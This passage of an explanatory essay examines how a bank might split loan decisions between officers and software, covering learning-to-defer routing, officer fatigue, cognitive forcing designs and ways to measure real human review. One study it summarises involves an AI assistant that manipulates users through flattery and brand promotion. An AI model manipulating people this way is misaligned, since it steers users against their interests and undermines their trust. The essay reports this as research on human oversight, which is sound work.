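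| Automated decision | Many similar cases; the machine is more accurate; mistakes are small and reversible; someone measures them | Small overdrafts for long-standing customers |

Volume and speed favour automation only if the machine is good enough at the job. Robodebt quickly applied one bad calculation to hundreds of thousands of people, which multiplied the harm.

High stakes make both a person's and a machine's mistakes more harmful, so they are a better reason to test both before choosing than to give the decision to a person. Irreversibility is a good reason to require approval instead of a veto, since a late veto is useless if, for example, a payment can't be recovered.

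Requiring both a person and a system to approve a decision reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. Suppose the loan officer and the software each wrongly approve 10 per cent of bad loans and wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both must approve, only 1 per cent of bad loans get through, but 19 per cent of good borrowers are refused. That may make sense for a $500,000 loan but not for an overdraft.

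One serious danger can outweigh several reassuring features. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an AI agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, the scale of possible harm and what the agent is allowed to do. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier. An average would hide the danger, because an agent that scored 3 for irreversible actions and 1 on everything else would average only 1.17. But any agent with full authority to carry out transactions scores a 3, so most lending agents would end up in the top tier. The bank can learn from the framework that these agents need care, but not which mode to use.

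It is harder to score the information that the officer has and the software lacks. In Amin and colleagues' model, the amount of overlap between the person's information and the software's determines whether working together helps. The bank could ask its officers to write down, for a sample of files, any fact that influenced them but that the software never received. If most of the notes are empty, the officers are probably adding little information, though they may still be catching errors.

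People also have preferences about who decides. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, collected about 1,000 survey responses on 100 tasks, from housework to medical diagnosis. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any task, and mostly wanted a person to lead with AI help. Their trust in the machine predicted their answers better than perceived risk did. Opinions may have changed since 2019, and the survey can't show who would do the tasks better. But a bank still has reason to ask its customers, because those who hate an arrangement may leave.

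The best division can also vary within one organisation. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) simulated a supply chain run by AI agents. More autonomy helped the companies furthest from the customer and harmed those closest to it, although autonomy was only weakly linked to costs overall. A bank that gives software more freedom in one department should therefore be wary of copying the arrangement in another.

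*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) emphasises the type of task and the relative ability of person and machine. Routing often looks attractive because relative ability can differ from one application to the next.

### Learning to defer

Software can decide only the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. This method, called *rejection learning*, applies a fixed penalty for each case passed on, as if the person were equally good at all of them. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed *learning to defer*, which replaces the fixed penalty with the loss expected if that person decides that case.

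Madras and colleagues give the example of software that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send these cases to a doctor because the software's confidence is low. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the software should decide despite its low confidence. It should also send the doctor some cases in which its confidence is fairly high, if the doctor knows that illness well. They apply the same reasoning to fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients and the software's are less so, the software should send the doctor fewer of that group's cases.

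Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the most accurate router sends a case to the person when

chance that the person is right ≥ chance that the machine's best answer is right.

When mistakes differ in cost and people's time is expensive, the rule becomes: send the case to the person if

machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking.

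The router has to estimate how well the officer and the software would each do on a case, using only the data available to the software. It can learn from past files that officers tend to do well on small shops they have visited, but it has no data on what the officer will notice in the bakery.

Mozannar and Sontag also show why it can be a mistake to train the software first and add the router later. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert judges the larger one perfectly. A simple model fitted to both groups does badly on both. If the expert handles the larger group, the model can be fitted to the smaller one and do well. A bank could likewise train its software mainly on the loans the software will decide. The software might then be useless on restaurant loans, so the bank would need another person to decide them when its restaurant specialist is ill.

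### Ten thousand loans

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a year, of which 8,000 are clear and 2,000 are unclear. An officer needs 15 minutes for each one.

| Who decides | Errors on clear cases | Errors on unclear cases | Total errors | Officers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Officers alone | 1,100 | 400 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Software decides clear cases, officers unclear ones | 400 | 400 | 800 | 500 |
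| The same, but officers' accuracy on unclear cases falls to 65% | 400 | 700 | 1,100 | 500 |

Routing the unclear cases to the officers prevents 200 errors, even though the officers make 50% more errors than the software overall. If an error costs $1,000 and an officer's time costs $40 an hour, the bank spends $20,000 to save $200,000. A 15-minute review then costs $10, so it is worthwhile whenever the officer is more than one percentage point more likely to be right than the software.

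The saving depends on the officers getting 80 per cent of the unclear cases right. The software gets 70 per cent right, so if the officers' accuracy falls below that, the bank would make fewer errors by leaving those cases to the software. At 65 per cent, the bank would pay for 500 hours of work and have 100 more errors than if the software had decided alone.

The example also shows how learning to defer differs from sending every doubtful case to the officers. Suppose 500 of the unclear applications come from seasonal businesses, and the software is wrong on 30 per cent of both these and the other 1,500. The officers are wrong on 200 of the seasonal applications (40 per cent) and 200 of the others (13 per cent). A router that uses only the software's confidence sends all 2,000 to the officers. One that also uses the officers' record leaves the seasonal applications to the software, which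 reduces total errors from 800 to 750 and the officers' work from 500 hours to 375.

These numbers are harder to find than to use. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, so it might lend to a small random sample of those it would narrowly refuse, accepting some losses to find out. It also has to keep checking how well the officers judge clear cases, which they no longer see. They could judge a few as an exercise, with no effect on the applicants.

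Some evidence suggests that routing can work outside invented examples. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, where routing by the AI's confidence did best, their method also accurately predicted how collaboration policies would perform on new data. A bank may therefore be able to compare several arrangements on its records before trying one on customers.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had people solve visual puzzles with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's probabilities for each answer solved 60.5 per cent. The researchers calculated that this group would have scored 69.5 per cent under a rule that used the AI's answer when its top choice had a much higher probability than its second, and the person's answer otherwise. The group had only 20 people, and nobody used the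 rule in practice, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### What if the officer gets tired?

Most routers treat a person's accuracy as constant throughout the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of the healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. If the loan officers' accuracy on unclear cases fell by as much, they would make about 220 more errors, more than the 200 that routing prevents in the example.

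Routing may cause such a drop, because it removes the easy files and leaves officers with only the hard ones. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose accuracy rises briefly as she warms up, then falls with each case she receives. The router therefore shouldn't fill her morning with files where she is only slightly better than the software if a difficult fraud case may arrive in the afternoon. In simulations where each router sent the person the same share of cases, the paper's fatigue-aware method was more accurate than routers that ignored fatigue.

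Mou and colleagues instead let the router learn how a person's accuracy changes over a working session and update its estimate from their recent results. They tested it on recorded answers from three people who had labelled pictures. Compared with an ordinary router, it raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of their other tests used simulated people, and in the chest X-ray test they exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make differences between the methods visible.

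A bank that waits two years to learn whether a loan was good can't update its router every few minutes. But in Mou and colleagues' picture-labelling simulations, most of the gain came from using the typical pattern over a session, and removing recent feedback lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. The bank could learn that pattern from past loan files, or simply limit how many unclear applications an officer gets in a day.

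A router that stops sending cases to a tired officer also stops collecting data on her accuracy, so it may not detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use these data to monitor individual workers, and that a mistaken estimate of the officer's accuracy would remove human oversight where the software is wrong.

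### Do designs that make people think first work?

When an officer receives a case with the software's recommendation, the screen's design can encourage her to think before accepting it. A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that interrupts quick acceptance, for instance by making her wait or answer a question.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three of these forcing designs with 199 people who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it. One group had to click to see the AI's suggestion, one had to decide alone before seeing it, and one had to wait 30 seconds for it. The AI was right three-quarters of the time. When it picked the wrong ingredient, people using a forcing design followed it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation.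 People using a forcing design found the right ingredient in 27 per cent of these cases, compared with 8 per cent for the other group, but people with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time.

Over all the questions, the forcing designs made no significant difference to accuracy (57 per cent correct against 56). Since people using them did better when the AI was wrong, they probably rejected more of its correct suggestions. The arithmetic implies that they got roughly 67 per cent right when the AI was right, compared with 72 per cent for the others. Forcing people to think may therefore replace some overreliance with underreliance, which would benefit the bank only if wrongly following the software does more harm than wrongly overruling it.

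Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer each puzzle and rate their confidence before seeing an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw it, still far below the AI's record of about 76 per cent, which they had been told. For each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that they would switch to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42 per cent. Recording a view first may therefore protect bad judgements as well as good ones. Everyone in the experiment recorded an answer first, so it can't show how much doing so mattered. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who formed a view first did no better once the AI had become useless.

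Asking people questions about the AI's plan has had mixed results too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks with AI drafts, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some people had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some got no questions. Those who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate feedback. Participants found the questions about changes more helpful, although the group that got only those questions accepted the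 most faulty drafts.

A warning may work better if people can dismiss it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings with 150 people whose AI assistant sometimes used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or promoting a brand. Without a warning, people followed the assistant's steering 72 per cent of the time. This fell to 54 per cent with a warning they could dismiss. With a warning that required a written reply before they could continue, it was 63 per cent, which was not significantly different from either. The software accepted any reply, so some people may have typed a word just to continue. The results also may not apply to work such as reviewing a loan file, which is quite different from choosing a hotel with a manipulative assistant.

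Explanations may help more on some tasks than on others. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, people who saw explanations written by a language model corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's errors on logic questions from a law-school test, the best result of any design. On visual puzzles they corrected only 16.2 per cent, the worst result, although the differences between designs on that task were not significant. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of an explanation to force them to work out the rest. This reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but less than a full explanation did. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some studies have found that forcing designs worsen automation bias.

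Software could also give the best case for each option and recommend neither. *Show me the evidence* (2026) groups this approach, called *evaluative AI*, with cognitive forcing as a way to make people consider the evidence themselves. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggested something similar after their agent influenced so many analysts. None of the forcing experiments above tested it. It should make one-sided persuasion harder, but the software would still choose which options to argue for, and two good arguments take longer to read than one recommendation.

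These results are too mixed to justify choosing a design just because it sounds thoughtful. Recording the officer's view first is the design most worth testing, mainly because the bank has no other way to learn what she would have done without the software.

### How can a bank tell whether its officers are deciding?

The share of recommendations that officers override is not very informative by itself. Suppose three officers each review 1,000 recommendations to approve or refuse, 50 of which are wrong.

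| Officer | Overrides | Correct overrides | Wrong recommendations left standing | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Ben | 50 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 46 | 0 | 46 |

Ana and Ben override equally often, but Ben's overrides remove a net 20 errors, while Ana's add a net 10. When there are only two possible answers and all mistakes cost the same, overrides help if more than half are correct. The share of correct overrides can also mislead, because Chloe is right every time she overrides yet leaves 46 of the 50 errors in place. Cohen and colleagues therefore report two figures: how often people accept correct answers and how often they correct wrong ones. Ben accepts 98 per cent of correct answers and corrects 70 per cent of wrong ones, while Chloe accepts 100 per cent and corrects 8 per cent.

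The bank will know the outcomes of only some overrides, and a small number of outcomes is weak evidence of an officer's skill. An officer who is right on six of ten may be skilled, but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 38 per cent of the time.

*Blind second reviews* measure how much the recommendation influences people. Another officer judges the same file without seeing the software's recommendation or the original decision. If the bank's officers agree with the software on 97 per cent of files when they see its recommendation, and equally skilled colleagues agree on 80 per cent when they don't, seeing the recommendation probably changes about one decision in six. In the Dane County bail trial, a similar comparison found a much smaller difference.

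If the software is better than the officers, though, its influence on those 17 percentage points of decisions may mostly be an improvement. The blind reviewer can also be wrong, and officers with the same training may make the same mistakes. The bank therefore needs to compare both groups' decisions with known outcomes, or with the judgments of a panel that has studied the disputed files in depth.

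Yin and colleagues would pay bonuses based on planted errors, which can also test whether an officer catches mistakes. The tests must include correct recommendations, as Ghosh and colleagues' did, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. The planted errors also need to resemble real mistakes. A misplaced decimal point is easy to spot, but a summary that omits a missed payment may not be. The 17 scientists interviewed for Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* made a similar point about research, saying they might need to know which sources an agent had left out as well as whether its final answer was right.

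An officer who catches 24 of 40 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 60 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be from 45 to 74 per cent. The test may also overstate her usual performance if she knows it is running. The bank has to withdraw each planted case before it takes effect, or a real applicant could receive a false refusal.

*Time per case* is the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to misread. Nobody can read a 30-page file in 20 seconds, so very short times are good evidence that an officer isn't judging cases. Long times are much weaker evidence that she is, because she may leave a file open while she does something else. Comparing times across cases is more informative. An officer who spends two minutes on routine files and twenty on unusual ones is probably reading them, while one who spends 40 seconds on everything probably isn't. If the bank sets a minimum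 time, officers can leave files open longer, and the measure stops being useful.

Asking officers what they noticed cannot replace these tests. In *AI Watchdog*, 80 per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the dismissable warning changed participants' behaviour but had no measurable effect on how much manipulation they reported.

### When should the results change the mode?

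The bank should decide before a test which result would make it change the arrangement. Otherwise, managers can explain away any result that goes against their view of the software. In the 10,000-loan example, the threshold for the unclear cases is 70 per cent accuracy, or 71 per cent once the bank counts the officers' time.

The bank needs to check many cases to tell whether the officers' accuracy is above or below the 70 per cent threshold. If they get 65 of 100 checked cases right, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so their true accuracy could easily be above 70 per cent. If they get 260 of 400 right, the margin is just under five points, and the bank can be fairly confident that their accuracy is below the threshold. Those 400 cases are a fifth of the year's unclear applications.

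A bad result doesn't always mean that the software should take over. If officers do well in the morning and badly in the afternoon, the bank should first reduce their workload. If they do better in blind reviews than when they see the recommendation, the bank should hide it at least until they have recorded a view. If their overrides are usually wrong on one kind of loan but right on another, the bank can remove their power to override for the first kind only, if the law allows it to automate those decisions. If nobody catches the planted errors even with enough time and information, requiring approval adds delay without much protection, and the bank should look for another safeguard or stop using the software for those loans.

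Decisions made by software need a similar threshold for returning them to people. The bank might return small loans to officers if the default rate exceeded a set level for two months, or if appeals showed that the software often wrongly refused applicants from a particular group. Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. A software update can make earlier test results irrelevant, even if the screen looks the same.

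When a mistake would be severe and irreversible, waiting for 400 cases is unreasonable. One fraudulent payment of $40,000 may justify pausing automatic payments during an investigation, although a single case is weak evidence of the average error rate. Pausing causes little disruption if officers can take over for a week, which is a reason to keep enough of them practiced at the work.

A small lender with 50 applications a year could never collect enough cases for most of these tests. It could use evidence from similar lenders, but their borrowers and officers may differ from its own. A safer approach would be to start with small loans and reversible decisions, and to have two people closely review every case in which the officer and the software disagree.
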